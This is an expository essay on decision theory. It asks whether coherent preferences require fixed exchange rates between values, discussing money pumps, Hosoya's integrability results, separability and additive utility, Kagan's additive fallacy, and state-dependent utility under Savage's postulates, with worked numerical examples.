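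With two values there is always a hill. At each bundle we can draw a short line showing the trades the agent is indifferent to. These lines join into curves that never cross, like the one running through Karim's table, and a welcome step always leads from a lower curve to a higher one. With three values, the trades to which the agent is indifferent form a small flat tile at each bundle instead of a line, and the tiles may not fit together into surfaces.

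With three or more values, systems of rates hardly ever satisfy Ville's axiom. Hosoya shows that the systems that do are nowhere dense among all the possible ones, which means that every region of possible systems, however small, contains a smaller region where every system fails the axiom. A line drawn across a sheet of paper is nowhere dense in the sheet in the same way, and a dot placed at random will almost certainly miss it.

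### A cycle in three goods

An example shows what goes wrong. Suppose an agent values an extra A at the number of Bs it has, an extra B at the number of Cs, and an extra C at the number of As. It starts with 3 A, 1 B and 2 C, and somebody offers it six swaps, each of one unit for one unit of another good.

| It has (A, B, C) | It gives | It gets | Worth of what it gives | Worth of what it gets |
|---|---|---|---|---|
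| 3, 1, 2 | 1 A | 1 C | 1 | 3, falling to 2 |
| 2, 1, 3 | 1 A | 1 B | 1, rising to 2 | 3 |
| 1, 2, 3 | 1 C | 1 B | 1 | 3, falling to 2 |
| 1, 3, 2 | 1 C | 1 A | 1, rising to 2 | 3 |
| 2, 3, 1 | 1 B | 1 A | 1 | 3, falling to 2 |
| 3, 2, 1 | 1 B | 1 C | 1, rising to 2 | 3 |

The worths change during each swap, but at every moment the agent values what it is getting more than what it is giving up. After the last swap it again has 3 A, 1 B and 2 C.

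The agent has lost nothing so far, but the trader can easily profit from these trades. If he hands over only 0.9 of a unit for every unit he receives, the agent still welcomes every trade, but it ends with 2.8 A, 0.8 B and 1.8 C, which is less of everything than it had at the start.

The agent's rates form a cycle because the influence between the goods runs only one way. Having more B makes A more valuable to it, but having more A raises the value of C and doesn't change the value of B. If the agent instead valued each good at the total amount it had of the other two, the influence would be mutual, and the score A × B + B × C + A × C would represent its preferences. All six bundles in the table would have a score of 11, so the agent would have no reason to give up anything to trade around the cycle.

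Hosoya gives a formula that tests for this without any search for loops. Write x₁, x₂ and x₃ for the amounts of three goods and g₁, g₂ and g₃ for their worths. Ville's axiom requires

g₁(∂g₂/∂x₃ − ∂g₃/∂x₂) + g₂(∂g₃/∂x₁ − ∂g₁/∂x₃) + g₃(∂g₁/∂x₂ − ∂g₂/∂x₁) = 0

at almost every bundle. Each bracket compares how two goods affect each other's worth. For the agent in the table, the left side comes to x₁ + x₂ + x₃, which is never zero while it has anything at all. With ten values, the test amounts to 36 separate equations that have to hold almost everywhere. That is the same 36 as before, when the agent could choose nine constant rates freely and had to work out the other 36 from them, except that it now has to get them right at each bundle.

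Economists took a while to accept the condition. Antonelli had solved the mathematical problem by 1886, according to Suda, in *Vilfredo Pareto and the Integrability Problem of Demand Functions*. Pareto addressed it in his 1906 book, and after the mathematician Vito Volterra criticized his treatment, he tried to develop a theory of the consumer without the condition. He connected the condition with the order in which people consume things. Paul Samuelson argued in 1950 that a consumer who violates it is "easily cheated". He imagined someone who is indifferent between a first bundle and a second, between the second and a third, and between the third and a smaller version of the first. Such a person will accept all three swaps and end up with, say, nine tenths of everything he had. Hosoya proves that any agent that violates Ville's axiom can be led through a three-swap loop of this kind.

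### Rates with no cycle that still waste money

*Ville Axioms and Consumer Theory* (Hurwicz and Richter, 1979) shows that an agent can satisfy Ville's no-cycle condition and still violate even the weak axiom of revealed preference. The axiom rules out buying one bundle when a second is cheaper and then, on another day, buying the second when the first is cheaper.

Hosoya gives an example of how this can happen. An agent has two values, and the worth of each equals the amount the agent already has, so the more it has of something, the more it wants another unit. With only two values there can be no cycle, and the score is the sum of the squares of the two amounts. The agent shops in the way economists before Jevons imagined, stopping when its own exchange rate matches the market's. With $5 to spend, and prices of $1 for A and $2 for B, it stops at 1 A and 2 B. With the prices swapped, it stops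 at 2 A and 1 B. Each time, the bundle it buys in the other case would have cost only $4.

By its own score, the agent has also chosen the worst way to spend its $5. One A and 2 B score 1 + 4 = 5, while 5 A would have scored 25. The agent's rate matches the market's at this minimum because small shifts in spending there barely change the score, as would also be true at a smooth maximum. To rule this out, Hosoya adds a second axiom, which roughly requires that the agent never prefer two extremes to a mixture of them. Together, the two axioms are equivalent to maximizing utility in the ordinary sense.

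The two axioms also determine whether an agent can reach the best bundle when it knows only its current worths. Hosoya models an agent that keeps making trades it welcomes, using any rule to choose the next one. If the agent meets both axioms, it is sure to settle at the best bundle. If it violates Ville's axiom, some of those rules will keep it trading in a cycle forever, with every trade looking like an improvement.

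### The money pump index

An observer rarely gets to see an agent's rates at every bundle. Usually there is only a record of what it bought and at what prices. Dziewulski, Lanier and Quah (2024), in *Revealed preference and revealed preference cycles*, survey the work that began with a theorem of Sydney Afriat's from 1967, which covers this situation. If a shopper buys one bundle when she could have afforded another, the purchase reveals that she likes the first at least as much, and if the other was cheaper, that she prefers it. Afriat showed that some utility function on which more is better explains a set of purchases exactly when these revealed preferences contain no cycle. (Without the requirement that more is better, the theorem would be empty, because a function that scores every bundle the same explains any purchases at all.)

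Afriat's test only says yes or no. Echenique, Lee and Shum, in *The Money Pump as a Measure of Revealed Preference Violations*, wanted to know how bad a failure is, and they measured it by the money that a clever trader could make out of it. For a cycle of n purchases, with bundle xₖ bought at prices pₖ, the money pump index is

MPI = Σ pₖ·(xₖ − xₖ₊₁) / Σ pₖ·xₖ

where the bundle after the last one is the first again. The bottom line is what the shopper spent on all the purchases in the cycle. The top line is how much she would have saved in total if she had bought the next bundle in the cycle each time, at the prices she was facing.

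*Revealed preference with optimal transport* (Lanier, Polisson and Quah, 2026) uses the same purchases as the valley example. The agent spent $10 on two bundles that it could have bought for $8 in the opposite order. A trader who knew its habits could buy each bundle on the day it was cheaper, sell it to the agent on the other day and keep $2. The index is that $2 divided by the $10 the agent spent, or 20%.

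Echenique and colleagues applied the index to the food shopping of 494 households at four supermarkets in a Midwestern city between 1991 and 1993, grouped into 26 periods of four weeks. They found cycles in the purchases of 396 households, about 80%. The index averaged about 6%, which comes to roughly $12.80 on the average monthly food bill of $213. This is a share of the spending inside a cycle, averaged over a household's cycles, so it doesn't mean that a trader could have taken 6% of everything these families spent on food.

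Pairs of purchases revealed inconsistency in 395 households, and allowing cycles of three or four periods added just one more. The 26 periods allow about 4 × 10²⁵ cycles, too many to check. *Tractable Estimation of the Money Pump Index* (Kader, 2026) has since estimated the average over cycles of all lengths by sampling, and the results for the 396 households are close to the original ones.

The families may not really have been inconsistent. Echenique and colleagues used shelf prices, but families paid a different price in about one purchase in seven, mainly because of coupons. When the researchers allowed for price errors as large as the typical coupon discount, no violation was large enough to count as evidence against a perfectly consistent household. Their test is biased towards finding no significant violations, but even when they assumed errors a fifth of that size, only about 5% of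 the violations were significant.

When the researchers simulated 494 households that divided their budgets at random, only three or four failed the test, far fewer than in the real data. One likely reason is that a household that spends a random share of its budget on coffee still tends to buy less coffee when the price goes up, which is most of what the test checks. Passing the test is therefore weak evidence that anyone has weighed one thing against another.

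### Pumps that require money to have a constant value

The money pump index counts only purchases that no utility function could explain. Lanier and colleagues study a stricter standard, under which an agent fails if a trader could profit by rearranging its purchases in any way. A sensible person can fail it. Suppose a student buys one loaf for $1 in a lean week and two loaves at $2 each after she gets paid, spending $5 in total. A trader who bought two loaves in the cheap week and one in the expensive week would spend $4, sell her what she wanted on both occasions and keep $1.

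The student's preferences contain no cycle. She never turned down the larger bundle, because in the lean week she couldn't afford two loaves. She cared more about a dollar when she had fewer of them. An agent avoids every pump of this stricter kind exactly when it acts as if it maximized the utility of what it buys minus what it pays, with a dollar always counting the same.

What a claim about money pumps can establish therefore depends on the definition of a money pump. If a money pump is a loop that leaves the agent with less by its own standards, the agent needs only rates without cycles to avoid one. If it is any pattern from which a trader could make money, the agent must also give money a fixed value, so the argument now requires constant rates for at least one good. The student has no reason to accept this added requirement. She paid $1 more than she might have, but in the lean week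 she couldn't afford to buy a second loaf and store it.

### Whether the condition is minimal

The no-cycle condition puts only a minimal limit on what an agent may care about. The agent can have any number of values. If the rates are constant, it can freely set one rate for each value after the first. If the rates vary, it can use any score that rises as it gets more of each value.

If an agent has a rate between every pair of values at every bundle, Hosoya's theorem shows that having no cycles is equivalent to having a utility function. Someone who says that coherence requires only the absence of cycles, and not a utility function, therefore has to deny that the agent has all those rates.

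The condition is also hard to meet by accident, since nearly every system of rates for three or more values fails it. Hosoya adds that this shows how much we assume about people when we model them as maximizing utility, but is no reason to reject the axiom. The result treats all possible systems alike, as if agents picked each rate independently, but whether a system meets the condition depends heavily on where its rates come from. An agent that works out its rates from a single score meets it automatically. So does one for which the worth of each value depends only on how much of that value it has, because every bracket in Hosoya's formula is then zero. A hospital where one committee trades nurses against beds, another beds against drugs and a third drugs against nurses will almost certainly fail.

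How much this failure matters depends on its size. If the three committees' rates multiply to 0.99 instead of 1, the hospital loses 1% each time somebody trades it around the loop. The hospital can stop the loss without changing the rates if each committee turns down swaps that are less than about a third of 1% better than fair.

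## Exchange rates that change with how much there already is

An agent whose preferences have no cycles can rank outcomes by any score that rises as it gets more of each value, and very few of those scores have fixed rates. Coherence implies fixed rates only if we add two assumptions, that the rate between two values doesn't depend on how much the agent has of a third, and that it doesn't depend on how much the agent has of those two. Both assumptions have defenders, but neither follows from the ban on cycles.

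### Parks and libraries

Suppose a city council scores each plan by adding the square root of the number of parks to the square root of the number of libraries. With 100 parks and 1 library, a small increase in libraries is worth ten times as much to the council as an equal increase in parks, because the slope of the score is 1/(2√1) = 0.5 for libraries and 1/(2√100) = 0.05 for parks. With 25 of each, the two increases are worth the same. Each further unit of a value adds less to the score than the one before, which economists call diminishing returns.

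All the plans in this table score 11, so the council is indifferent between them.

| Parks | Libraries | Parks it would give up per library to reach the next row |
|---|---|---|
| 100 | 1 | 6.3 |
| 81 | 4 | 3.4 |
| 64 | 9 | 2.1 |
| 49 | 16 | 1.4 |
| 36 | 25 | |

The rate falls by more than three quarters from top to bottom. As with Karim's price for a free hour, the change creates no cycle, because all the rates come from one score.

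This freedom makes the agent harder to predict. In *The Possible Incommensurability of Utilities and the Learning of Goals*, Edmonds describes a chess player who judges positions by the number of pieces, the progress of the pawns, control of the central squares and the time left on the clock. The player's trade-offs between these vary from one position to the next, and Edmonds doubts that a utility function with such shifting rates would explain or predict much. In chess there is a fairly good answer to this doubt, because the player wants the central squares only as a means to winning, and how much they help depends on the position. But when an agent wants things for their own sake, an observer may have no further goal from which to work out the rates.

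The observer may then have a lot to learn. In an exercise in the textbook chapter *Separability*, an agent has ten basic desires, each either satisfied or not. Each of the 1,024 possible combinations might need its own score. If every desire contributed separately to the score, ten numbers would be enough.

### When a third value changes the rate

Values make separate contributions only if the agent's preferences satisfy preferential independence, also called separability. A group of values is preferentially independent of the rest if the agent's preferences between bundles that differ only in that group don't depend on what the bundles have in common. *Revealed Invariant Preference* (2024) restates this as an invariance, in which replacing the part that two bundles share with any other shared part doesn't change which bundle the agent prefers. If a pair of values is preferentially independent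 of the rest, the exchange rate between them doesn't depend on how much there is of any other value.

Ines, a gardener who cares about her income, leisure and health, fails this condition. She scores each day as her income in euros plus 10 × health × hours of leisure, with health rated from 0 to 10. When her health is at 7, she would give up €70 for another free hour. When it is at 2, she would give up only €20, because she would spend the hour in bed. If her employer offers her an hour off for €46, she accepts when she is well and refuses when she is ill. Her preferences contain no cycle because they follow a single score, so coherence gives her no reason to settle on one price for an hour.

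Health and leisure are complementary for Ines, meaning that more of one makes the other worth more compared with some third thing, here money. Bergstrom, in *Lecture Notes on Separable Preferences*, gives the example of a commuter who prefers a car to a bicycle if she has ten gallons of petrol, but prefers the bicycle if she has none.

Looking at one value at a time won't always reveal a failure of separability. Ines always wants more income, more leisure and more health, however much she has of the other two, but her preferences are only weakly separable in the terms of *Separability*. The paper gives the example of someone looking for a flat who prefers 50 square metres in the centre to 40 at the beach when both cost £500 a month, but prefers the beach flat when both cost £400. He may still prefer a cheaper flat to a more expensive one whenever they have the same size and location. Strong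 separability also requires that his preferences between combinations of size and location don't depend on the price.

### From independence to an additive score

In 1960 the economist Gérard Debreu proved that strong separability is what it takes for the contributions to add up. Suppose an agent can compare all bundles, has no cycles, doesn't reverse a preference because of a tiny change in a bundle, and has at least three values that make a difference to its preferences. Then it has an additive utility function,

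u = v₁(x₁) + v₂(x₂) + … + vₙ(xₙ),

exactly when every group of its values is preferentially independent of the rest. The rate between the first two values is v₁′(x₁)/v₂′(x₂), and no other value appears in it. Ralph Keeney and Howard Raiffa presented the theorem in their 1976 textbook on decisions with several objectives, and people who advise governments and companies still rely on it.

Giving the council a third value, swimming pools, shows how the proof might go. Starting from some plan, we call a small increase in parks one step. We then find an increase in libraries and an increase in pools that the council considers exactly as good, and call each of those one step too. A plan with the park and library steps shares the park step with a plan that has the park and pool steps, so by independence the council must be indifferent between them, as it was between the library step and the pool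 step alone. The same reasoning covers the plan with the library and pool steps. All three plans can therefore have a score of 2, and the council can look for a second park step that is worth as much as the first. By repeating this with smaller and smaller steps, it can measure each value in units of equal worth. The rows of the table are one step apart in this sense, so going from 1 library to 4 is worth as much as going from 4 to 9.

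With only two values, this argument has no third value to work with, and the agent has to meet a further condition. *A Theory of Network Games Part 1* (2026) notes that one such condition, the hexagon condition, follows from independence when there are three values that matter, but is a separate assumption when there are two. Bergstrom shows what can go wrong with the score x₁ + x₂ + x₁x₂², which always rises with both values:

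- The bundles (1,1) and (3,0) both score 3.
- The bundles (3,2) and (8,1) both score 17.
- If the score came from adding two separate contributions, we could add these two equalities and cancel what appears on both sides. This would make (1,2) exactly as good as (8,0), but their scores are 7 and 8.

Debreu (1983, a reprint of the 1960 paper) connects the problem to geometry in *Topological methods in cardinal utility theory*. We can draw a map of all bundles of two values, with vertical lines for fixed amounts of one, horizontal lines for fixed amounts of the other, and curves joining bundles the agent considers equally good. The utility is additive if we can stretch the two axes so that all the curves become parallel straight lines. For the council, we can do this by plotting the square roots of the numbers of parks and libraries.

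The economist Terence Gorman proved in 1968 that if two overlapping groups of values are each independent of the rest, then so are the smaller groups into which they divide each other, and the groups formed by combining these. For ten values, we therefore need to check only nine overlapping pairs that link them all, instead of all 1,022 groups (leaving out the empty group and the full one). *Notes on separable preferences* (1984) gives examples in which this theorem fails under a weaker kind of independence. Roughly, the weaker kind allows an improvement within a group to make no difference overall, as a better engine makes no difference to someone without petrol.

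Analysts often assume independence without mentioning it. *On (Measurable) Multiattribute Value Functions* (Smith and Dyer, 2021) describes how advisers to the US Air Force in the 1990s compared 43 concepts for space and air systems using an additive score with 134 attributes. The advisers said only that they had used standard techniques.

Even when independence holds, an analyst can easily get the additive score wrong. Smith and Dyer imagine a patient who judges a life by multiplying its quality, on a scale from 0 to 1, by the square root of its length in years and by a term for what she can spend. Her preferences are additive, because taking logarithms turns the product into a sum that ranks every life in the same order. If an analyst asked her which quality of life is halfway between 0.2 and 1, she would naturally say 0.6. But if she expected to live 50 years, she would give up 40 of them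 to raise the quality from 0.2 to 0.45, and the same 40 to raise it from 0.45 to 1. The score has to reflect the trades she would make, which can differ from how big an improvement feels to her, so its halfway point should be 0.45. A score built on 0.6 may rank her options wrongly.

### From an additive score to fixed rates

The council's score is additive, but its exchange rates still vary. Preferential independence means that if two bundles contain the same amount of something, changing that amount equally in both never reverses the agent's preference. Fixed rates require a stronger kind of independence, in which adding the same amount of anything to both bundles never reverses the preference, even if the bundles started with different amounts of it.

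The council fails this test. If it has nothing, it would rather get 9 parks than 4 libraries, because the parks score 3 and the libraries score 2. But if it already has 16 parks, it would rather get the libraries, because 16 parks and 4 libraries score 6, while 25 parks score only 5.

An agent that passes the test has a linear score, u = w₁x₁ + … + wₙxₙ, like the one Nadia used for her two jobs. The rate v₁′(x₁)/v₂′(x₂) has to be the same whatever the amounts are. If we hold x₂ still and let x₁ grow, v₁′ can't change, so v₁ is a straight line, and the same goes for every other value. (The stricter kind of money pump, the one that caught the student buying bread, requires a constant slope for money only.)

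Whether the test is reasonable depends on the value. Robert thinks the thousandth life he saves matters as much as the first, and many people would agree. Hardly anyone thinks that about a city's thousandth park. Robert's view is a moral claim about lives, and someone can reject it without being incoherent.

### Kagan's additive fallacy

Moral philosophers have had a similar dispute about independence. In 1975 James Rachels described two men who each set out to drown a cousin. One drowns his cousin. The other finds his cousin already drowning and lets him die. Rachels thought neither man behaved worse, and concluded that the difference between killing and letting die can't matter in euthanasia either.

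Kagan (1988), in *The additive fallacy*, objects to this kind of reasoning, which he calls a contrast argument. Such arguments test one factor in a single pair of cases and apply the result everywhere. He says they assume, without argument, that the moral status of an act is a sum in which no factor's contribution depends on the other factors. Suppose that killing someone counts as −10 and letting them die as −4, but that self-defence multiplies either number by zero. Then the difference between killing and letting die would disappear when the victim is an attacker, but remain when the victim is a hospital patient.

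Rachels's argument needs a weaker assumption than that moral factors add. It would still work if the other factors multiplied the difference between killing and letting die by positive numbers, because a difference of zero in one case would then be zero in every case. The argument fails only if some factor can cancel or reverse the difference. But the story of the cousins doesn't rule that out, since both men act from the same murderous motive, which might be what makes the difference seem unimportant.

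On a view often attributed to Kant, happiness makes things better when the person is virtuous and worse when the person is vicious. Brown (2020), in *The Significance of Value Additivity*, argues that even this view is compatible with additive value, and that the mistake is to add naively. If the value of "X and Y" were always the value of X plus the value of Y, then "X and X" would be worth twice as much as X. But "X and X" is the same thing as X, so everything would have a value of zero. Brown instead adds up only parts that don't overlap.

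Suppose that virtue with happiness is worth 6, virtue with unhappiness 4, vice with unhappiness 2, and vice with happiness 0. The smallest parts in Brown's scheme are facts that rule out just one of these combinations. Ruling out vice with happiness is worth 4, ruling out vice with unhappiness 2, ruling out virtue with unhappiness 0, and ruling out virtue with happiness −2. A person who is virtuous and happy rules out the other three combinations, which gives 4 + 2 + 0 = 6, and the other totals are also correct. The method works for any four numbers. So Brown has shown that additivity in this sense is harmless, but it is no use to Rachels, because we can't use a principle that fits every possible set of verdicts to infer a verdict about one case from a verdict about another.

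Schwarz, in *Is value additive?*, gives a reply that bears more directly on exchange rates. He likes cycling and he likes music, but he doesn't like them together, because he can't focus on either. Schwarz concludes that focus is a further thing he cares about, and that whenever values seem to interact, we have left something off the list. In Kant's case it is people getting what they deserve. (Schwarz adds that additive doesn't mean linear, since a value might contribute the logarithm of its quantity.)

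We can treat Ines in the same way. Perhaps she cares about healthy leisure, which we can measure by multiplying her health by her free hours. Her score is then her income plus 10 times her healthy leisure, and the rate between them is fixed at €10 a unit. So whether her rates vary depends on how we list her values. The new list is wrong if she wants health for more than her free time, for example if she also wants to be healthy at work.

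Schwarz presents additivity as a constraint on how we should think about value. He says it is compatible with any ranking of complete outcomes, since as a last resort we can treat the whole outcome as a single value. Additivity therefore can't show that anyone's preferences are incoherent. It may also require more than independence. A commenter on Schwarz's post points out that the theorem requires the possible values to have no awkward gaps. If the happiness of deserving people always mattered more than the happiness of undeserving people, an outcome's possible values might fall into two separate ranges, and no amount of happiness for the undeserving would match a value in the upper one. Schwarz agrees that this could happen but isn't sure it is a serious problem.

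### Small changes to large totals

An agent whose values have diminishing returns can still have good reason to use nearly constant rates for small changes, because a short enough stretch of a curve is almost straight. Suppose a government uses the council's score for a country with 10,000 parks and 10,000 libraries. Each extra park then adds about 0.005. If the government uses that figure for 100 new parks, it expects a gain of 0.5, and the true gain is 0.499. If it uses the same figure for 10,000 new parks, it expects a gain of 50 but gets 41. If it uses the figure for closing all its parks, it expects to lose 50 but would lose 100.

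This is also why the agents Hosoya describes judge only small trades by their current rates. Whether a trade is small depends on the totals. Nadia's choice between 3 evenings and 4 changes her total by a third, so she shouldn't expect one rate to cover it. A €1,000 donation to prevent malaria or build schools hardly changes how much malaria or schooling there is in the world, so the donor can use one rate for the whole sum even if she thinks both have diminishing returns. The argument is therefore strongest for an agent that cares about the world at large and controls very little of it.

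It doesn't work for every score. If Alice makes fruit salads that each need one apple and one orange, and she has 10,000 of each, then another apple is worth nothing to her, but losing one means she can make one fewer salad. Her score has a corner at that point, however closely we look.

Small changes also add up. Suppose someone keeps offering the country 1.01 parks for a library. This is a good trade at first, but after 99 trades parks are common enough, and libraries scarce enough, that the government should stop. If it kept using its original rate, it would trade away every library, and its score would fall from 200 to 142. The same thing can happen when no single agent does much. If a hundred officials each made 100 of these trades, each would change the totals by only about 1% and would seem to have stopped at about the right time, but together they would have traded away all the libraries.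 So each official has to consider what the others are doing before treating the rate as constant.

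## Exchange rates that change with the state of the world

Ines, the gardener, would pay €70 for a free hour when she is well and €20 when she is ill. So far we have counted health as one of her values, something she might trade for income. But she can't choose whether she is ill on a given day, so we can also treat her health that day as a state of the world. Her exchange rate between money and time then depends on the state.

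Money can also be worth more in one state than in another. A euro is worth the same to Ines whether she is ill or well. Her neighbour Paul spends his spare money on travel, so an extra euro is worth only half as much to him when he is ill in bed. Both have state-dependent utility, which means the score of a bundle depends on the state in which they get it.

Suppose Paul thinks he has a 10% chance of being ill next month, and a euro is worth half as much to him when he is ill as when he is well. A euro that he gets only if he is ill counts for 0.1 × 0.5 = 0.05, and a euro that he gets only if he is well counts for 0.9 × 1 = 0.9. He would therefore swap 18 euros of the first kind for one of the second. This is coherent, and Baccelli (2017) points out in *Do bets reveal beliefs?* that economists who study insurance often assume that people are like Paul. But an observer who assumes that a euro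 is always worth the same to him will read 18 to 1 as his odds against illness, and conclude that he puts his chance of illness at about 5%.

### Savage's third and fourth postulates

The observer's assumption comes from the standard theory of choice under uncertainty, which the statistician Leonard Savage published in 1954. He started from preferences between acts, where an act gives the agent some consequence in each state, and derived a probability for every event and a utility for every consequence.

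Part of this derivation resembles Debreu's theorem, with states in place of values, and gives the agent an additive score with one term for each state. According to *State Dependent Expected Utility for Savage's State Space* (1999), state-dependent expected utility is the same as this additive score when there are finitely many states. Each term is the probability of the state multiplied by the value of the consequence in that state. To separate these two factors, Savage used two further postulates. The third is that an agent that prefers one consequence to another outright also prefers it given any event that matters to its choices. The fourth is that which of two events the agent would rather bet on doesn't depend on the size of the prize.

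Baccelli tests these postulates on a Mr Smith, whom the economist Robert Aumann invented in a letter to Savage. Mrs Smith is about to have an operation that will either cure or kill her. Her husband is a surgeon, and she wants to work out from his bets what he thinks of her chances. If she lives, $x is worth x to him. Baccelli considers four ways he might react if she dies:

| Worth of $x to him if she dies | His real probability that she dies | What his bets suggest | Postulate he violates |
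|---|---|---|---|
| √x | 1/2 | It depends on the prize | Fourth |
| −x | 1/3 | Less likely than an impossible event | Third |
| The same for every x | 1/2 | 0 | None |
| x/2 | 1/2 | 1/3 | None |

In the first row, Mr Smith becomes more cautious about money if his wife dies. Suppose he can bet either on her death, which has probability 1/2, or on her surviving and a spinner landing on red, which has probability 1/10. For a $100 prize he chooses the second bet, because 0.1 × 100 = 10 is more than 0.5 × √100 = 5. For a $9 prize he bets on her death, because 0.5 × √9 = 1.5 is more than 0.1 × 9 = 0.9. In the second row, he gives up worldly things if she dies. He prefers a dollar to nothing if he must receive the same in both states, but if she dies he prefers nothing.

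None of these husbands makes a dominated choice, since each follows a single score. Baccelli argues that the measurement needs the two postulates to work, but that rationality doesn't require them. That seems right, because becoming more careful with money after a death in the family isn't irrational.

The last two rows are more troubling for Savage's method because those husbands satisfy all his postulates, yet their bets still give the wrong probabilities. So the postulates rule out only some kinds of state-dependent utility. To rule out the rest, Savage also had to assume that a consequence is worth the same in every state, and no choice between acts could confirm that.

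### Dollars and yen

Mark Schervish, Teddy Seidenfeld and Joseph Kadane made the same point in 1990 with a currency example. In a version with simple numbers, a merchant thinks two states are equally likely and values a dollar the same in both. A dollar buys 100 yen in state A and 150 yen in state B.

| | State A | State B |
|---|---|---|
| Merchant's probability | 0.5 | 0.5 |
| Value of 300 yen | $3 | $2 |
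| What she would pay for a bet that wins 300 yen in this state | $1.50 | $1.00 |

She would pay $2.50 to get 300 yen whichever state occurs, of which $1.50 is for the yen in A and $1.00 is for the yen in B. An observer who thinks that she values yen equally in both states will divide each price by $2.50 and infer that she gives A a probability of 0.6 and B a probability of 0.4. If he had offered her bets in dollars and assumed that she values dollars equally in both states, he would have inferred 0.5 for each. Both accounts predict every bet she will make. In the dollar account, a dollar has a value of 1 in each state. In the yen account, it has a value of 100 in A and 150 in B, and 0.6 × 100 equals 0.4 × 150, so she still treats a dollar in one state as worth a dollar in the other.

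This works for any probabilities, as Baccelli (2019), in *The Problem of State-Dependent Utility*, shows in one line. Suppose the agent's probability for state s is p(s) and its utility there is uₛ. Pick any other probabilities q(s), so long as none of them is zero, and multiply the utility in each state by p(s)/q(s). Then

q(s) × [p(s)/q(s)] × uₛ = p(s) × uₛ

in every state, so each act keeps its old score. Someone who saw all the agent's choices between acts could not say which probabilities were the real ones.

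An observer can still learn the exchange rate between two goods in the same state, because the multiplier p(s)/q(s) applies to both equally and cancels out. From Ines's choices, an observer can infer that an hour is worth €20 to her when she is ill and €70 when she is well, but not whether she neglects her ill days because she thinks they will be rare or because she cares less about what happens on them. Likewise, a council that spends a lot on flood defences may expect floods or may especially dread them.

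For predicting the council's budget, this doesn't matter. It matters to someone who wants to use the agent's beliefs, as Mrs Smith does.

### Attempts to separate beliefs from values

Savage answered by describing the consequences in more detail, so that Mr Smith receives "$50 and the operation has failed" instead of $50. Like Schwarz's advice to add focus to the list of values, this always removes the problem on paper. But Savage's theory requires preferences over every combination of states and consequences, so Mr Smith would have to evaluate an act that gives him $50 and a successful operation even if the operation fails. Savage admitted to Aumann that the problem was serious, but wrote, according to *Belief identification by proxy* (Tsakas 2023), "I am willing to live with it until something better comes along".

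The economist Jacques Drèze had proposed something else in 1961, which was to study agents who can influence the state. His example was an archer. Suppose the archer hits the target with probability 0.8 when he tries to hit it and 0.1 when he tries to miss. To explain his bets with other probabilities, an observer has to multiply every chance of a hit by some number a and every chance of a miss by some number b, and divide the utilities by the same numbers. The new probabilities must add up to 1 in both cases:

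0.8a + 0.2b = 1
0.1a + 0.9b = 1

The only solution is a = b = 1, so the observer has no freedom. If the archer couldn't influence the result, there would be one equation with infinitely many solutions.

With more states, the agent needs correspondingly more ways to influence them. Baccelli's version of the result also assumes that trying to hit takes the archer no more effort than trying to miss, and that what a dollar is worth to him in a state doesn't depend on which bet he took. The result doesn't apply to Mr Smith, who can't affect his wife's operation. Baccelli finds that the same mathematics can identify the beliefs of some agents who don't maximize expected utility, such as one that holds several sets of probabilities and judges each act by the set that gives it the lowest expected utility. But if an agent does maximize expected utility and has no influence over the state, its choices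 between acts are not enough to identify its beliefs.

Schmeidler, Karni and Vind (1983), in *On State Dependent Preferences and Subjective Probabilities*, add hypothetical preferences to an agent's real ones. Suppose money is worth half as much to Mr Smith if his wife dies, and in his real bets he values a dollar if she lives as much as two dollars if she dies. If he would trade at the same rate when imagining that a fair coin decides the operation, his real odds must also be even. But the answer can depend on which imaginary odds we choose, so the 1983 theory doesn't guarantee a unique probability, as *On the Determination of Subjective Probability by Choices* points out. A related theory by Karni and Schmeidler does guarantee one, but it requires Mr Smith to compare things nobody could ever offer him a choice between, such as "$100 and the operation has succeeded" and "$0 and the operation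 has failed", though he may well have a preference.

A woman's husband is paralysed and may recover. She is indifferent between buying and not buying insurance that costs $10,000 and pays $100,000 if he doesn't recover. If a dollar were worth the same to her either way, she would have to think his chance of recovery was 90%. But money may be worth more to her if he can enjoy it with her, so her estimate may not be 90%. Tsakas therefore looks for a second fact, which he calls a proxy, that the agent has no reason to care about once she knows the state (here, whether her husband recovers).

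Now suppose he joins a drug trial, with equal chances of getting the drug or a placebo. She may care a great deal whether he recovers, but given either outcome, she doesn't care which pill he took. Her bets about the pill therefore reveal her beliefs, provided each bet is settled only if he recovers or only if he doesn't. Say they imply an 80% chance that he got the drug if he recovers and a 40% chance if he doesn't. If r is her probability that he recovers in the trial, then 0.8r + 0.4(1 − r) = 0.5, so r = 0.25. The chance that he both gets the placebo and recovers is 0.2 × 0.25 = 0.05. Since half of all patients get the placebo, his chance of recovering on it is 10%, which is the chance of recovery she gave him before anyone mentioned the trial.

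A dollar must then be worth 81 times as much to her if he recovers as if he doesn't. That is hard to believe, but Tsakas made up the numbers to show how far apart the two estimates can be. His method still needs assumptions that no one can verify from her choices, including that she accepts the 50% figure and thinks the placebo does nothing.

We could also ask the agent what it believes. *When Agents Say One Thing and Do Another* (2026) proposes a way to check a language model's answer. If the model acts on the belief it reports, its choices should depend on the details of a case only through that belief. This check catches some false reports, but a model whose values vary with the details would fail it even if its reports were honest.

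Beliefs and values are hard to separate in practice, even when an observer can assume state-independent utility. In *Sensitivity to Subjective Expected Utility Maximization*, Helzner (2026) simulated agents of this kind and tried to recover their beliefs and utilities from their choices. He could estimate how closely they followed expected utility, but at realistic sample sizes he could barely separate the beliefs from the utilities. Replacing some of the choices with ones that had known probabilities, which should help in principle, narrowed the uncertainty about the utilities by less than 1%.

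### Prices set in advance

A trader who knows Ines's rates can profit from the gap between €70 and €20 without exploiting her. He sells her an hour off for €69 on a day when she is well, and buys one from her for €21 on a day when she is ill. The two trades transfer €48 from her to him, but she has exchanged an hour in bed for an hour in the garden, and by her own rates she has gained €1 on each trade.

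To pump her, he would have to bring her back to where she started with less, and he can't, because an hour when she is ill and an hour when she is well are different goods. She can price both before she knows which state will occur. If she is ill one day in ten, her prices for tomorrow are:

| | One euro | One free hour | Rate once she knows the state |
|---|---|---|---|
| If she is well | 0.9 | 63 | €70 an hour |
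| If she is ill | 0.1 | 2 | €20 an hour |

These four numbers work like any other list of prices, so trades at the rates between them can't form a losing cycle. Learning the state doesn't create one either, because the probability of illness appears in both numbers of the bottom row. When she wakes up ill, it cancels and leaves the €20 she planned on.

Neither the trader nor the agent needs to know how the agent's prices divide into probabilities and values. Nau (1995), in *Coherent Decision Analysis with Inseparable Probabilities and Utilities*, shows that small money bets reveal only probabilities distorted by what money is worth to the agent in each state. Nau adds that these bets still contain enough information to find the agent's best decision, which is the one that avoids a sure loss.

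### Values that change over time

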